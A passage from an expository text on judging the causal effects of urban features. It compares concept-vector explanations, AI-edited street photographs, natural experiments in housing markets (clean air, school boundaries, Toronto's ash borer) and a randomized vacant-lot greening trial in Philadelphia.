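| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The two columns rank the aspects in the same order, and Abraham and colleagues consider them well aligned. But the model's response to service is about 45% larger than the readers', so a restaurant owner who used the model to choose between a better cook and better-trained waiters would overestimate the benefit of better-trained waiters. The readers' column also measures only how people rate a text, and good service could affect diners differently.

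Abraham and colleagues then tested how well several explanation methods, including TCAV, could estimate the model's response to each edit without access to the rewritten text. Their baseline was a simple form of matching. To estimate the effect of friendlier service on a review with good food, it finds a different real review with good food and friendly service, then subtracts the original review's prediction from that review's prediction. No method beat this baseline at estimating the direction or size of the effect, and only one, which removes a concept from the network's activations, tied with it on direction. The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, which used information about which aspect would change and in which direction, along with estimated labels for all the aspects. TCAV had none of this information.

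Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, later compared newer methods on the same restaurant reviews while withholding one or two of the four aspects from the methods. With one aspect withheld, the average error in explaining BERT was 1.52 for the matching baseline, 1.10 for a regression on the remaining aspects, and about 1.0 for two newer methods. Matching therefore no longer had the lowest error, although errors remained substantial. Withholding a second aspect raised the regression's error to 1.29. Gao and Chen also show algebraically that a missing concept biases the estimated effects of the observed ones.

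Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that the reviews are short, that four unconnected aspects are too simple, and that a human rewrite only approximates the text that would have existed if the meal had been different. They wrote explicit causal rules linking a set of concepts and had a language model turn each combination of concepts into a text. When they change one concept, the rules update the concepts it influences before the language model writes the new version. They built three data sets this way, on disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence prediction, and tested explanation methods on five models. Matching methods performed best overall, this time using the internal representations of a model trained on the same data, but they still left much room for improvement.

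The estimated effect of a concept depends on whether the experiment also changes the things that concept affects. Adding trees to a photo of a street leaves the same cars parked and the same shops open. If trees draw more cafés, the edited photo misses that part of their effect, just as a regression that controls for street temperature misses the benefit of shade.

Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly the models themselves responded. Models trained on their data could track the effects that the rules had built into it. Some general-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, hardly responded to demographic concepts like a candidate's race, possibly because the developer had trained them not to. A model's low sensitivity to a concept therefore doesn't prove that the concept has no influence on outcomes.

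### Whether a concept vector gives the same answer twice

Editing requires a good editor and a separate run for every change. TCAV needs only a few dozen example images, which is much of why it appeals to analysts of street photographs. Research from 2025 and 2026 has examined whether its results are repeatable.

The analyst has to choose a layer of the network, and He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, found that the score for one concept varies widely between layers. In some layers, irrelevant concepts such as "dotted" get high scores for the class "zebra". To reduce this variation, they compress the vectors from all layers into a common form, merge them into one and translate the result back for each layer. The scores then agree much better, partly because the merging step trains the vector to reduce the variance between layers. If the vectors from most layers mix up trees with wealth,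 the merged vector probably will too.

The random images that stand for "not the concept" are another source of variation. Wenkmann and Garreau found that adding more of them reduces the variance of the TCAV score less reliably than that of the concept vector. In many of their tests, the score's variance stopped falling. They attribute this to photographs whose sensitivity is close to zero, because a tiny change in the vector's direction flips the sign and changes the score. They recommend splitting the random images into many modest sets, computing a score from each and averaging the scores.

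Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute that advice. Splitting the images makes each vector noisier and pulls the average towards 0.5. They would use all the images for one vector and replace the yes-or-no count with

score = average over photographs of Φ( S(x) ÷ τ(x) ),

where S(x) is the sensitivity for photograph x, τ(x) is its standard error, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Take a street whose estimated sensitivity to greenery is 0.001 with a standard error of 0.002. The ordinary method counts it as a full "yes", though a rerun could easily turn it into a "no". The formula gives Φ(0.5), or about 0.69. A street with the same sensitivity and a standard error of 0.0002 would count as nearly 1. In their model of the noise, a variant of the formula set to match the average over many runs has a variance about a third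 lower, and it needs only one vector.

The dependence on random images also opens the method to manipulation. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, call the choice of these images rather arbitrary and built an attack to show the worst case. The attacker chooses a sign for each class, then adjusts the concept vector so that as many of the sensitivities as possible have that sign. In a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, this moved the sensitivities of three classes up or down at will. They demonstrated the attack on one layer of one network, so we know that it is possible but little about how much ordinary, honest choices of images matter. Still, a consultant who wanted greenery to look important or unimportant could manipulate the result to some extent.

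*ICON decomposition* (2026) lists the mixing of correlated concepts as a distinct problem from instability, and none of these repairs addresses it.

### Income and liveability from the air

Obadic, Levering and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes*, applied TCAV to models of whole cities. One model estimates household income in Paris from 18,446 aerial photographs, using tax returns from 2015. The other estimates liveability, a composite score of about 100 factors, in 13 Dutch cities from 51,781 photographs. They used seven kinds of land cover as concepts, including vegetation, water, paved surfaces and three densities of housing, and took the examples from a set of aerial photographs of France.

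Before fitting the final estimate, they trained the network to place photographs with similar outcomes close together. This raised the share of variation in the test data that the model accounted for from 55% to 65% for income, but the share stayed at 49% for liveability. Inside the network, the photographs ended up roughly in a line from low income to high. Low- and middle-income areas lay nearest to the concepts of medium-density housing and paved surfaces, and high-income areas lay nearest to vegetation.

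Obadic and colleagues then measured how sensitive each estimate was to vegetation and found the highest sensitivity where income or liveability was already high. They conclude that areas at the lower end "do not benefit much from adding vegetation". They attribute the pattern to an urban-rural gradient, in which well-paid urban districts have amenities but often lack access to nature. They present these results as insights for urban planning and suggest that the method could yield more.

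The study by Obadic and colleagues gives a city little reason to plant its trees in its richest districts, though a literal reading of the result would suggest doing so. They moved activations along a concept vector, inside a network they had trained to arrange its activations by income. They did not add vegetation to any photograph or neighbourhood. They count the arrangement by income as a gain in interpretability, because each concept then corresponds to a range of incomes. But it also means that a vector towards "vegetation" points largely from poor to rich. The model's estimate therefore rises along the vector partly because the vector points towards higher incomes, and this would be true even if the greenery itself had no influence on the estimate.

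The size of the effect is also unknown. Obadic and colleagues rescaled the sensitivities to run from −1 to 1, separately for positive and negative values, so readers can't convert them to euros. They also replaced the plain gradient with integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path from a black image to the real one and multiply that average by the distance between the two. The result is closer to a total contribution than to the model's response to slightly more greenery.

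A further difficulty is that the outcome, household income, belongs to the people who live in a place, and a new park does not raise their wages. If average income did rise after planting, the most likely reason would be sorting, with richer households moving in. Obadic and colleagues are careful in the caption to their chart of these sensitivities, where they write that more vegetation increases the income that the model perceives, but in the main text they write that the areas benefit.

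### Editing street scenes

Tang and Law (2026), in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, went further and edited the photographs. Stephen Law also worked on the London price model. The outcome here is perceived safety, meaning how safe from crime and disorder a street feels to someone looking at a picture of it. Tang and Law call each proposed change a "lever", but in the stricter sense introduced earlier, these are only candidate levers.

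Tang and Law sampled 50 street scenes, ten each from Amsterdam, Abuja, San Francisco, Santiago and Singapore, covering a range of starting scores. For each scene, a model that handles both images and text proposed five small changes from a fixed list, such as removing graffiti from a particular wall or adding modest greenery near an entrance. An image generator, Qwen-Image-Edit, then made up to five attempts at each change. GPT-5.4 checked that the picture still showed the same place, that the change stayed in the intended spot, that the result looked realistic, and that the requested change was recognisable.

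Of the 250 proposed edits, 177 passed, and every scene had at least one that passed. Of the 73 rejected edits, 45 showed no visible change at the target and 25 had changes that spread to other parts of the picture. Repairs to street lighting passed least often, at 30%. The generator put shrubs on the wrong verge in one rejected edit from Abuja, and in one from Amsterdam it turned shop windows into black openings instead of making them transparent.

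Tang and Law scored each surviving edit with a network trained on Place Pulse 2.0, a large dataset in which people picked the safer-looking of two street photographs. On average, an edit raised the score by 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Edit | Number that passed | Mean change in safety score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repainting a crosswalk | 15 | +0.767 | +0.255 to +1.261 |
| Adding greenery | 32 | +0.650 | +0.241 to +1.070 |
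| Repainting lane markings | 30 | +0.485 | +0.045 to +0.934 |
| Cleaning surfaces | 38 | +0.352 | +0.026 to +0.684 |
| Removing litter | 25 | +0.296 | −0.128 to +0.743 |
| Repairing lighting | 8 | −0.232 | −0.598 to +0.173 |
| Trimming tree canopy | 14 | −0.245 | −0.952 to +0.446 |
| Reducing signs | 5 | −0.631 | −1.294 to −0.151 |
| All edits, including ten of other types | 177 | +0.366 | +0.199 to +0.537 |

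The effects varied widely around this average. Single edits changed the score by between −3.6 and +3.8, with a median of only +0.184, and 82 of the 177 edits did not raise it by more than 0.1. The gains came mainly from Santiago (+0.742), San Francisco (+0.704) and Amsterdam (+0.400). The mean change was about zero in Singapore and slightly negative in Abuja. The intervals are probably too narrow, because Tang and Law resampled the edits individually even though several came from the same scene.

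In the most telling comparison, adding greenery raised the score, while trimming overgrown trees lowered it on average. Planners trim trees so that pedestrians can see further and be seen, which urban design theory links to feeling safe. Better lighting has similar theoretical support, but its estimated effect was also negative. Tang and Law suspect that the scorer may follow a simple rule, "more green = safer". People tended to judge the greener streets in the Place Pulse photographs safer, so the scorer may penalise any loss of leaves, whatever its purpose. The intervals for trimming and lighting both include zero, and the lighting estimate is based on eight pictures, so the data are compatible with this suspicion but don't establish it.

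If the suspicion is right, the edit isolates the greenery within the picture but cannot separate it from wealth and upkeep in what the scorer learned. The +0.650 is a fair estimate of how this scorer responds to this generator's plants, but the scorer learned from comparisons between different places, where leafy streets also differ in those other ways. Tang and Law argue that the direction and relative size of the changes are still useful for deciding which edits to test on people, because the scorer rests on a very large number of human choices. That is reasonable for setting priorities, but it is less reassuring about greenery in particular, since the same human choices are the source of the correlation.

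Fresh crosswalk markings are meant to prevent traffic accidents, but the score is supposed to reflect fear of crime. Tang and Law leave open whether this result, the top one in their table, reflects something people feel or a quirk of the scorer.

Part of any shift could also come from the generator, which redraws the whole picture. The inspector was told to tolerate slight drift in tone and texture, and nobody has validated the scorer on edited images. As in the coin-toss check that Goyal and colleagues proposed, one could ask the generator for a change that should not affect safety and see whether the score moves. Tang and Law do not report such a test. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the average gain of 0.366 comes from passing a photograph through an image generator, which might well leave it cleaner and smoother.

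Tang and Law describe their work as a pilot and warn against treating the shifts as calibrated effects. They have not yet collected human judgements, but they plan to show people pairs of pictures in random order and ask which street looks safer. If people prefer the scenes with trimmed trees or repaired lamps, that would be good evidence that the scorer's rule about greenery is too simple. Because these judgements would be about pictures, trials on real streets would still be needed to find out whether a real lamp makes residents feel safer or reduces crime.

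## Natural experiments in housing markets

An edited photograph can show how a model responds to trees, but only sales records show how buyers respond, and ordinary sales records are confounded. A natural experiment, such as a new law, an administrative boundary or a pest, changes one feature of some places and leaves similar places as they were. Economists can use it to check an ordinary estimate of the feature's effect on price, which comes from comparing places that happen to differ in the feature. They estimate the effect again using only the differences the natural experiment caused. If those differences are random, or close to it, the second estimate is the causal effect, and the gap between the two is mostly error in the first.

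Let Z be 1 for the places that the event hit and 0 for the others, let P be the price and g the tree cover, and let Δ stand for a change over time. The simplest estimate is

effect = ( E[Δ ln P | Z=1] − E[Δ ln P | Z=0] ) ÷ ( E[Δg | Z=1] − E[Δg | Z=0] ).

Suppose streets in a storm's path lose 4 percentage points more tree cover than other streets, and their house prices then grow by 2 percentage points less. This implies that each point of tree cover is worth 0.5% of the price. Economists call exposure to the storm an instrumental variable. It must noticeably change tree cover, which an analyst can check. It must also be unrelated to anything else that would have moved prices, and it must affect prices only through tree cover. Analysts can probe these last two conditions but never fully confirm them. For example, the storm may also have lowered prices by damaging roofs.

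A hedonic regression is a prediction function, so a test of its slope is also a rough test of a predictive model's sensitivity to the same feature.

### Clean air in Boston

The best-known ordinary estimate comes from Harrison and Rubinfeld (1978), in *Hedonic Housing Prices and the Demand for Clean Air*, the source of the Boston data that Zhao and Hastie reanalysed. They wanted to put a dollar value on federal controls on car exhaust. For each of 506 census tracts, they related the median value of owner-occupied homes in 1970 to thirteen characteristics: two of the houses, eight of the neighbourhood, two of its accessibility, and the concentration of nitrogen oxides. The equation accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of home values. Its pollution term was

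−0.0064 × NOX²,

with NOX in parts per hundred million. At average values, one more unit of pollution went with a median home value $1,613 lower.

Because NOX is squared in the price equation, an extra unit lowers the price by about 5% in a tract with 4 units of pollution and by about 9% in a tract with 7. Without the square, the percentage would be the same everywhere. Harrison and Rubinfeld chose the exponent by trying many values and keeping the one that fitted best, but they had little confidence in exactly 2 and also reported benefits for exponents from 1 to 3. They found their benefit estimates rather sensitive to the form of the equation. Several curves fitted the data almost equally well but implied different values for clean air.

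Cars emitted only 79,388 of an estimated 201,743 tons of nitrogen oxides in the Boston area. The rest came from factories and other fixed sources, which tended to be in the central city. Particulates, such as soot and dust, came from much the same places. Harrison and Rubinfeld could not separate the effects of the two pollutants, and when they replaced nitrogen oxides with particulates in the equation, the other coefficients hardly changed. They took this as a sign that households dislike pollution in general. But one would expect the same result if both pollutants stood in for something else about central industrial districts, such as noise, that the thirteen variables missed.

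Many neighbouring tracts share a single pollution value because the pollution figures came from a computer model that divided the region into 122 zones. Only 96 of those zones lie within the study area, as Bivand (2017) notes in *Revisiting the Boston data set*. Bivand also finds that changing the units of observation changes the estimated willingness to pay for clean air.

Statisticians developing new kinds of regression later cited Harrison and Rubinfeld in papers on splines, variable selection and Bayesian methods, and many machine-learning students have practised on the data for the 506 tracts. The usual exercise is to predict the median home value as accurately as possible, which a student can do very well without considering how cleaner air would affect prices.

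Other economists repeated the original exercise in many cities. In 1995 Smith and Huang combined 37 of these cross-sectional studies, which compare different places at one time. The combined results implied an elasticity of roughly −0.04 to −0.07 for particulates, meaning that home prices fall by 0.04% to 0.07% with each 1% rise in particulates. A 10% drop in particulates would therefore go with a price rise of less than 1%.

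That is a small premium for something that affects people's health, and the survey alone could not explain it. Buyers may not have known about the danger; Harrison and Rubinfeld had warned that house prices can reflect only the benefits households perceive. Or the slopes may have been wrong, because polluted places also had jobs and other attractions that the studies had not measured.

### Pollution limits as a natural experiment

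*Does air quality matter* (Chay and Greenstone, 2005) uses the Clean Air Act as a source of variation in air pollution. The federal government set a limit on total suspended particulates, the dust, soot and smoke in the air. Counties above the limit had "nonattainment" status, and their polluters faced strict rules. Polluters in counties just below the limit did not, although the air there might be almost as dirty.

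During the 1970s, particulates fell much more in the nonattainment counties, and house prices there rose more. Chay and Greenstone used nonattainment status as their instrumental variable, so their estimate is essentially the difference in price growth divided by the difference in pollution changes. With invented numbers, if particulates fell by 15 percentage points more in nonattainment counties than in the others and prices grew by 4 percentage points more, the elasticity would be −4 ÷ 15, or about −0.27.

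Their actual estimates range from −0.20 to −0.35, so a 10% fall in particulates would raise home values by 2% to 3.5%, about five times as much as the older studies implied. They found similar results with two other designs, one based on the jump in regulation at the ceiling and one that matched regulated counties with similar unregulated ones. They associate the air quality improvements after the mid-1970s designations with a $45 billion rise in housing values in the nonattainment counties between 1970 and 1980. That figure measures capitalization, which can differ from what the cleaner air was worth to residents.

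Chay and Greenstone also estimated the slope with the usual methods, comparing counties at one date and tracking the same counties over time. Those estimates varied greatly with the choice of control variables and occasionally had what they call the "perverse" sign, with dirtier air going with higher prices, as in the earlier pollution example. One likely reason is that a boom in a factory county raises output, smoke and wages together. Tracking each county over time removes the effects of its permanent characteristics but not those of the boom.

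An analyst without a natural experiment can still rerun an ordinary regression with several reasonable sets of controls. If the slope changes sign from one set to another, that is a good reason not to act on any single estimate, just as it is when equally accurate models disagree.

Two doubts remain about the estimate. The rules for polluters may have eliminated factory jobs in some counties, which would have held house prices down and made clean air look less valuable than it was. House prices in counties on either side of the ceiling might also have diverged without the regulation. In an earlier working paper, *Does Air Quality Matter*, Chay and Greenstone (1998) stress that the regulation must be unrelated to unobserved shocks to a county's house prices over long periods. The tests with other designs make large errors of this kind less likely.

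Economists disagree about whether the natural experiment raised the estimate. *The True Cost of Air Pollution* (Sullivan 2016) compares dollar values and puts the gain from one unit less of particulates at $233 to $260 in Smith and Huang's survey, but $191 in Chay and Greenstone's natural experiment. A dollar value is a percentage effect multiplied by a house price, so it depends on which houses and which year's prices are used. The survey's figure also depends on which of its many scattered estimates is treated as typical. There is therefore stronger evidence that the ordinary slopes were erratic than that they were always too small.

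Sullivan considers all of these values puzzlingly low. They are a fraction of the cost of the deaths that pollution causes, even though house prices respond clearly to crime risk, school funding and local cancer risk, and people make an effort to avoid dirty air.

### One housing market or many

The ceiling affected whole counties, so Chay and Greenstone had to compare counties all over the country. In *A Theory-Based Approach to Hedonic Price Regressions with Time-Varying Unobserved Product Attributes*, Bajari, Cooley and colleagues (2010) object that this comparison assumes the United States is a single housing market. In a single market, one price function covers every house, and a given improvement in air quality has the same price everywhere. If Pittsburgh and Phoenix are separate markets, the price of floor area or clean air can differ between them and change at different speeds. Part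 of the gap in price growth between regulated and unregulated counties would then come from those changes rather than from cleaner air.

Bajari and colleagues also object more generally that an instrument may move the feature so little that the estimate is too imprecise to use, and that a regulatory threshold may reveal effects only over a narrow range of pollution when policymakers care about a wider one.

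Their alternative needs no outside event. It uses houses that sold twice. Suppose a house sold in 1998 for far more than its size, age and location would suggest. Buyers must have seen something that the economist's data lack, such as its "curb appeal". Write the first sale as

ln P₁ = α₁ + β₁x₁ + ξ₁,

where x₁ is the measured features and ξ₁ the value of the unmeasured ones. The first price reveals ξ₁. By the second sale it has become

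ξ₂ = γξ₁ + η,

where γ is the share that typically persists and η is news, such as a noisy neighbour moving in. Bajari and colleagues assume that buyers in 1998 could not predict η, because otherwise they could have earned easy profits. The economist can then replace the unmeasured quality in the second equation with what the first price revealed. One problem is left, since pollution may change at the same time as η. They deal with it by using the pollution level that buyers could have predicted at the first sale.

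For the San Francisco Bay Area between 1990 and 2006, this approach gave elasticities of −0.07 for coarse particles, −0.16 for sulphur dioxide and −0.60 for ozone, with all three pollutants in one equation. Simple comparisons between houses, or between two sales of the same house, considerably understated the benefits of cleaner air. The particle figure is much closer to zero than Chay and Greenstone's, but the two results do not contradict each other, because this one covers a different kind of particle and a different period and holds two other pollutants fixed.

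The method replaces one strong assumption with another, that buyers cannot predict η. If some buyers can tell which neighbourhoods will improve, the assumption fails and the estimate is biased. Bajari and colleagues tested whether returns on Bay Area houses were predictable and found evidence supporting the assumption. They concede that haggling moves individual prices away from what a house's features would justify.

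Chakma and Krause (2024), in *Where does Air Quality Matter*, studied how much local markets differ using a later Clean Air Act standard, the 1997 limit on fine particles (PM2.5), which took effect in 2005. They tracked more than 25,000 census tracts in metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2010, again using nonattainment status as the instrument. A one-unit fall in PM2.5 concentration raised house prices by about 5.8%, or $6,570 per home in 2000 dollars.

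They then sorted the tracts into eight groups by how readily builders in each area add homes when demand rises. Where building was hardest, cleaner air raised prices by 8.7% but hardly changed the population. Where it was easiest, the population grew by 5.7% and prices did not change significantly. The pattern largely held when they matched tracts on earlier trends in prices and population.

Los Angeles and Atlanta illustrate the difference, though much else happened in both cities. Over the decade, fine-particle pollution fell by 31% in Los Angeles and 26% in Atlanta. In Los Angeles, where geography and regulation restrict building, real house prices rose by 72% and the population by 3%. In Atlanta, real house prices rose by 5% and the population by 24%.

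The 5.8% is therefore an average over markets where the price effect ranges from nearly 9% to about zero. This variation supports the objection Bajari and colleagues raised, since a single national slope need not describe any particular city. It also supports the earlier point about housing supply, since residents of a place like Atlanta may value cleaner air even if prices there do not rise. Chakma and Krause calculate that allowing for new housing raises the estimated value of a one-unit improvement from $6,570 per household to between $7,360 and $14,384, depending on how they measure the ease of building.

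### Houses on either side of a school boundary

Good schools tend to be in prosperous, quiet suburbs with good services, so an ordinary regression of house prices on test scores attributes some of the suburb's value to its schools. In 1999 the economist Sandra Black avoided this problem in *Do Better Schools Matter?*, a study of Massachusetts suburbs that used the boundary design described earlier. Two houses on opposite sides of an attendance line within one school district can share the same taxes, shops and parks.

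Black compared such houses. In equation form,

ln P = α + β × test score + γX + K_b + ε,

where X is the features of the house and K_b is a separate constant for each boundary b. The constant absorbs everything that houses near the same boundary have in common, so β rests only on price differences across a line. Test scores 5% higher went with prices about 2.5% higher. The ordinary regression had given roughly twice that. About half of the apparent value of a good school therefore came from the surroundings.

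Sorting can bias a comparison of house prices on either side of a school boundary. Parents who care about schools and can afford higher prices buy on the side with the better school, so over the years the residents of the two sides come to differ. Builders may respond to the boundary too, so the houses may differ as well. Buyers on the better side then pay for the neighbours as well as the school.

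Bayer, Ferreira and McMillan studied this problem in 2007 using detailed census data for the San Francisco Bay Area. They found that incomes and education differed across attendance boundaries. As in Massachusetts, comparing houses on either side of a boundary gave a smaller estimate than the ordinary one. Adding the characteristics of the immediate neighbours reduced that smaller estimate by about half. They concluded that households would pay less than 1% more for a house when the local school's average performance rose by 5%.

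They found the same kind of error in what buyers seemed to pay to live near wealthier and better-educated people. Much of this apparent premium disappeared once the analysis allowed for unmeasured qualities of the neighbourhood. In their model of how households choose homes, a better school disproportionately attracts more educated households, though households differ greatly in whom they want to live beside.

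Black's estimate of 2.5% includes the effect of educated neighbours on prices, while Bayer, Ferreira and McMillan's estimate of less than 1% holds neighbours fixed. Some of those neighbours live there because of the school, so holding them fixed removes part of the school's effect on prices. A forecast of the tax base therefore needs Black's estimate. The smaller estimate is more useful to a school board that wants to know what parents would pay for better teaching. Neither estimate shows what would happen in the first year after the board redrew a school boundary, when the old residents would still be living on both sides.

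### The beetle in Toronto

The beetle in the Toronto study is the emerald ash borer, which reached North America by accident around 2000 and kills ash trees within one to four years. Han and colleagues explain why its damage was nearly random with respect to house prices. Toronto had planted elms along the streets of neighbourhoods that grew between 1900 and 1930. When Dutch elm disease killed the elms later in the century, cities commonly replaced them with ash. Other neighbourhoods had maples, which the beetle does not attack, so whether a street lost its trees after 2010 depended largely on which species the city had chosen.

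Han and colleagues combined about 457,000 home sales from 2007 to 2020 with the city's register of street trees and tree cover surveys from 2007 and 2018. Their instrument is the density of city-managed ash trees in each of about 45,000 postcodes. In a postcode with 0.003 more ash trees per square metre than another, tree cover fell by 4 to 5 percentage points and house prices by about 5%. The ratio is roughly 1% of price per percentage point of tree cover, and their full calculation gives 1.02%, or 0.45% for a single tree in an average postcode. The worst-hit postcodes lost about 7 points of cover and 7% of their house prices.

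Several checks support the causal reading. Before the infestation, the density of ash trees had no clear relation to the level of house prices or, in sales from 2002 to 2006, to their growth. Postcodes with many elms or maples showed no fall in prices after 2010. Across a range of alternative samples and controls, the estimate stayed between 0.84% and 1.55%. The estimate is less precise than this range suggests, because prices in neighbouring postcodes tend to move together. When Han and colleagues allowed for this across the city's fifty or so wards, the 95% interval ran from about 0.2% to 1.8%. In a 2025 version of the paper, they put the effect at 1.16%.

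The two ordinary estimates for Toronto given earlier are both lower than this. Tree cover is 32% in the leafier half of the city and 12% in the barer half, so the 8% price gap between them is about 0.4% per percentage point. The regression that tracks each postcode over time gives a slightly negative slope. Besides the cost of land, Han and colleagues attribute the low estimates to local development, which can change tree cover and prices together, and to errors in the tree surveys. If half of the measured change in tree cover is random error, an ordinary regression slope is half its true size.

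Temperature is a useful check because shade is known to cool streets. When Han and colleagues used the ordinary method of tracking postcodes over time, an extra point of tree cover was associated with slightly higher summer temperatures. When they used only the changes in tree cover caused by the beetle, an extra point lowered the surface temperature by 0.05 °C. The estimate for electricity use also reversed, from a rise of less than 0.1% to a saving of about 2.5% in July and August. The ordinary method gets the sign wrong where the true direction is known, which is good reason to distrust it for house prices.

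The cooling accounts for little of the price effect. Han and colleagues estimate that one point of tree cover saves a household about one Canadian dollar a month in energy over the year, while a 1% higher home value corresponds to about 25 dollars a month in rent. The natural experiment cannot show how much of the rest comes from beauty, comfort, cleaner air or the absence of dying trees. Where private gardens also held ash trees, some of the fall in prices could reflect the bill for removing them. An owner must pay around 1,500 dollars to remove a dying ash, and buyers may deduct that from their offers.

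Han and colleagues say their estimate lies within the ranges from two earlier studies of tree deaths, one of oaks on the Pacific coast of the United States and one of trees killed by bark beetles in the West. Li and Sun (2026), in *Ecological Shock and Heterogeneity of Hedonic Value of Tree*, also found that the loss of tree cover to the ash borer significantly lowered local property prices across the eastern United States.

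### No fixed correction

An official with only an ordinary estimate, or a model's sensitivity, might hope for a rule of thumb, such as halving every figure. The natural experiments rule this out:

| Comparison | Ordinary estimate | Estimate from a nearly random difference | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School test scores 5% higher, Massachusetts suburbs | Prices about 5% higher | Prices about 2.5% higher | 0.5 |
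| Particulates 1% higher, United States | Prices about 0.04–0.07% lower | Prices 0.20–0.35% lower | About 5 |
| One more point of tree cover, between Toronto postcodes | Prices about 0.4% higher | Prices about 1% higher | About 2.5 |
| One more point of tree cover, Toronto postcodes over time | Prices about 0.06% lower | Prices about 1% higher | About −18 |

Halving the estimate would have been right for schools but would have made the errors for air and trees worse. The two Toronto rows cover the same trees and sales but need different corrections. In the second row, no discount would help because the estimate has the wrong sign.

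The direction of the error depends on what else tends to come with the feature. An analyst who knows a city well may guess the direction correctly, but Han and colleagues had reasons to expect bias either way and could not have known in advance which bias would dominate.

The four comparisons in the table are not a representative sample, because economists look for natural experiments where they already suspect confounding, and a study that confirms an ordinary slope attracts less attention. The table shows how far ordinary slopes can be from the causal effect and in which directions, which is enough to rule out a single correction for all of them. It doesn't show how often an ordinary slope is roughly right.

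Bias may not explain all of each gap. A comparison of places at one date estimates the slope of that year's price function, while a comparison of changes over a decade also picks up movements in the function, as described in the section on capitalization. This could account for part of the difference between Smith and Huang's figure and Chay and Greenstone's.

### Applying a natural experiment elsewhere

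A natural experiment measures the effect of the change that happened, in the places where it happened. The Toronto estimate is an average. Han and colleagues found that an additional tree raises prices only in neighbourhoods that already have substantial tree cover, and that the premium is larger in affluent areas. If the official who wants to plant along the barest streets used the average, they would predict that five more points of tree cover would raise prices by 5%. The subgroup results suggest a rise close to zero. Han and colleagues think that public planting in areas with few trees could make later trees there more valuable, but the infestation did not test this because it only removed trees.

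Obadic and colleagues' model of Paris was also most sensitive to vegetation where incomes were high. The Toronto result makes it more plausible that wealthier, leafier places really differ in this respect, though the Toronto study concerns house prices and the Paris model estimates income.

Losing a tree is also different from planting one. The beetle removed mature trees, and buyers could see the gap. A city that plants a sapling waits 25 to 30 years for a replacement of the same size. In the meantime, buyers pay for a thin young tree and whatever they expect it to become. The Toronto data don't measure how much they would pay.

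Chay and Greenstone's elasticity comes from counties with the heavy pollution of the 1970s, so it may not hold for cleaner counties or later decades. They found modest evidence that a given improvement in air quality is worth less in communities with relatively high pollution, which fits the idea that people who mind dirty air least live where the air is dirtiest. If that is right, a figure from the dirtiest counties would understate what residents of cleaner ones would pay for the same improvement. Incomes, jobs and knowledge of the health risks have also changed since the 1970s, and the experiment provides no way to adjust the estimate for those changes.

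The effect of a small change also may not hold for a large one. An attendance boundary changes the school for one side of a street and leaves the rest of the market unchanged. If every school in a metropolitan area improved at once, parents could no longer gain an advantage by moving across a boundary, and the premium for a good school might shrink or vanish even though every child was better off.

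Most changes a city considers have no natural experiment. No event comparable to a beetle infestation or a federal ceiling has changed the amount of graffiti or the number of blank shopfronts. Bajari and colleagues give the lack of a suitable event as their first reason for seeking another method. The features that a model of street photographs ranks highly are often like these, in that no outside event has ever separated them from the kind of street that has them.

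## Randomized trials of the suggested changes

A city can isolate the effect of one feature without waiting for a beetle or a federal limit to change it. It can make the change, such as planting trees, in places picked by lottery and leave the others alone for a while. Because the lottery decides who gets the trees, wealth, upkeep and unmeasured factors do not confound the comparison on average. Unlike an edited photograph, a trial also lets residents respond to the change.

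Randomized trials are common for medicines and websites but rare for neighbourhoods. *Examining the effectiveness of place-based interventions to improve public health*, a review of reviews, covers only four studies of improvements to streets and other public spaces. Treating a place is expensive, so trials include few places, even when many people live in them. Carrying out the planned treatments is also hard. *Building a Culture of Health Through the Built Environment* reports that researchers submitted 567 vacant properties to the city of New Orleans for approval, and crews initially treated 296.

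### Vacant lots in Philadelphia

Branas, South and colleagues (2018), in *Citywide cluster randomized trial to restore blighted vacant land*, drew 541 vacant lots at random from across Philadelphia, grouped them into 110 clusters and randomly assigned each cluster to one of three conditions. In the main treatment, contractors cleared the rubbish, levelled the ground, sowed grass, planted a few trees and put up a wooden fence about a metre high, with openings so that residents could walk in. They then maintained the lot. A cheaper treatment was regular cleaning only, and the remaining clusters got nothing. The work took place in April and May 2013. The researchers compared police records for the 18 months before and after it, and interviewed 445 people who lived nearby.

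The clusters keep treated and untreated lots apart, but they cost statistical precision, because neighbouring lots share the same gangs and police patrols. A standard approximation is

effective number of lots = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of lots, m the number per cluster and ρ the correlation between lots in a cluster. With 541 lots, about 4.9 per cluster and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the trial would be as informative as one with roughly 183 unrelated lots.

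Earlier correlations had given the city no clear advice. Some studies associated dense vegetation with more crime and more fear, since bushes can hide an attacker. Others associated trees and green space with less violence. In the trial, greening reduced recorded crime by 4.2% and burglaries by 6.3% across all neighbourhoods. Drug offences and robberies did not change significantly. The best-known result is a 29% fall in gun violence, which is the largest of several estimates:

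| Change in gun assaults | All neighbourhoods | Neighbourhoods below the poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| Greening, by original assignment | −2.7% | −9.1% |
| Greening, adjusted for lots that changed condition | −5.8% | −17.4% |
| Greening or cleaning, by original assignment | −4.5% | −10.3% |
| Greening or cleaning, adjusted for lots that changed condition | −12.3% | −29.1% |

The unadjusted rows keep every lot in the group it was assigned by lottery. Some treated lots later deteriorated and some untreated ones improved, which dilutes the estimated effect. The adjustment uses the lottery as an instrumental variable, so the ratio of −10.3% to −29.1% implies that the lottery changed the eventual condition of only about a third of the lots in poor neighbourhoods. The unadjusted figure is the better guide for a city that expects similar lapses in its own programme. The adjusted figure is closer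 to the effect of changing a lot and keeping it changed.

The trial also doesn't show that greenery caused the result, because the main treatment combined grass and trees with cleaning, a fence and visible upkeep. Pooling the cleaned lots with the greened ones made the estimated effect on gun assaults larger, so cleaning alone probably worked at least as well as the full treatment. For burglaries and total crime, pooling made the estimated effect smaller. The trial therefore only partly answers whether an official should pay for trees or for rubbish collection.

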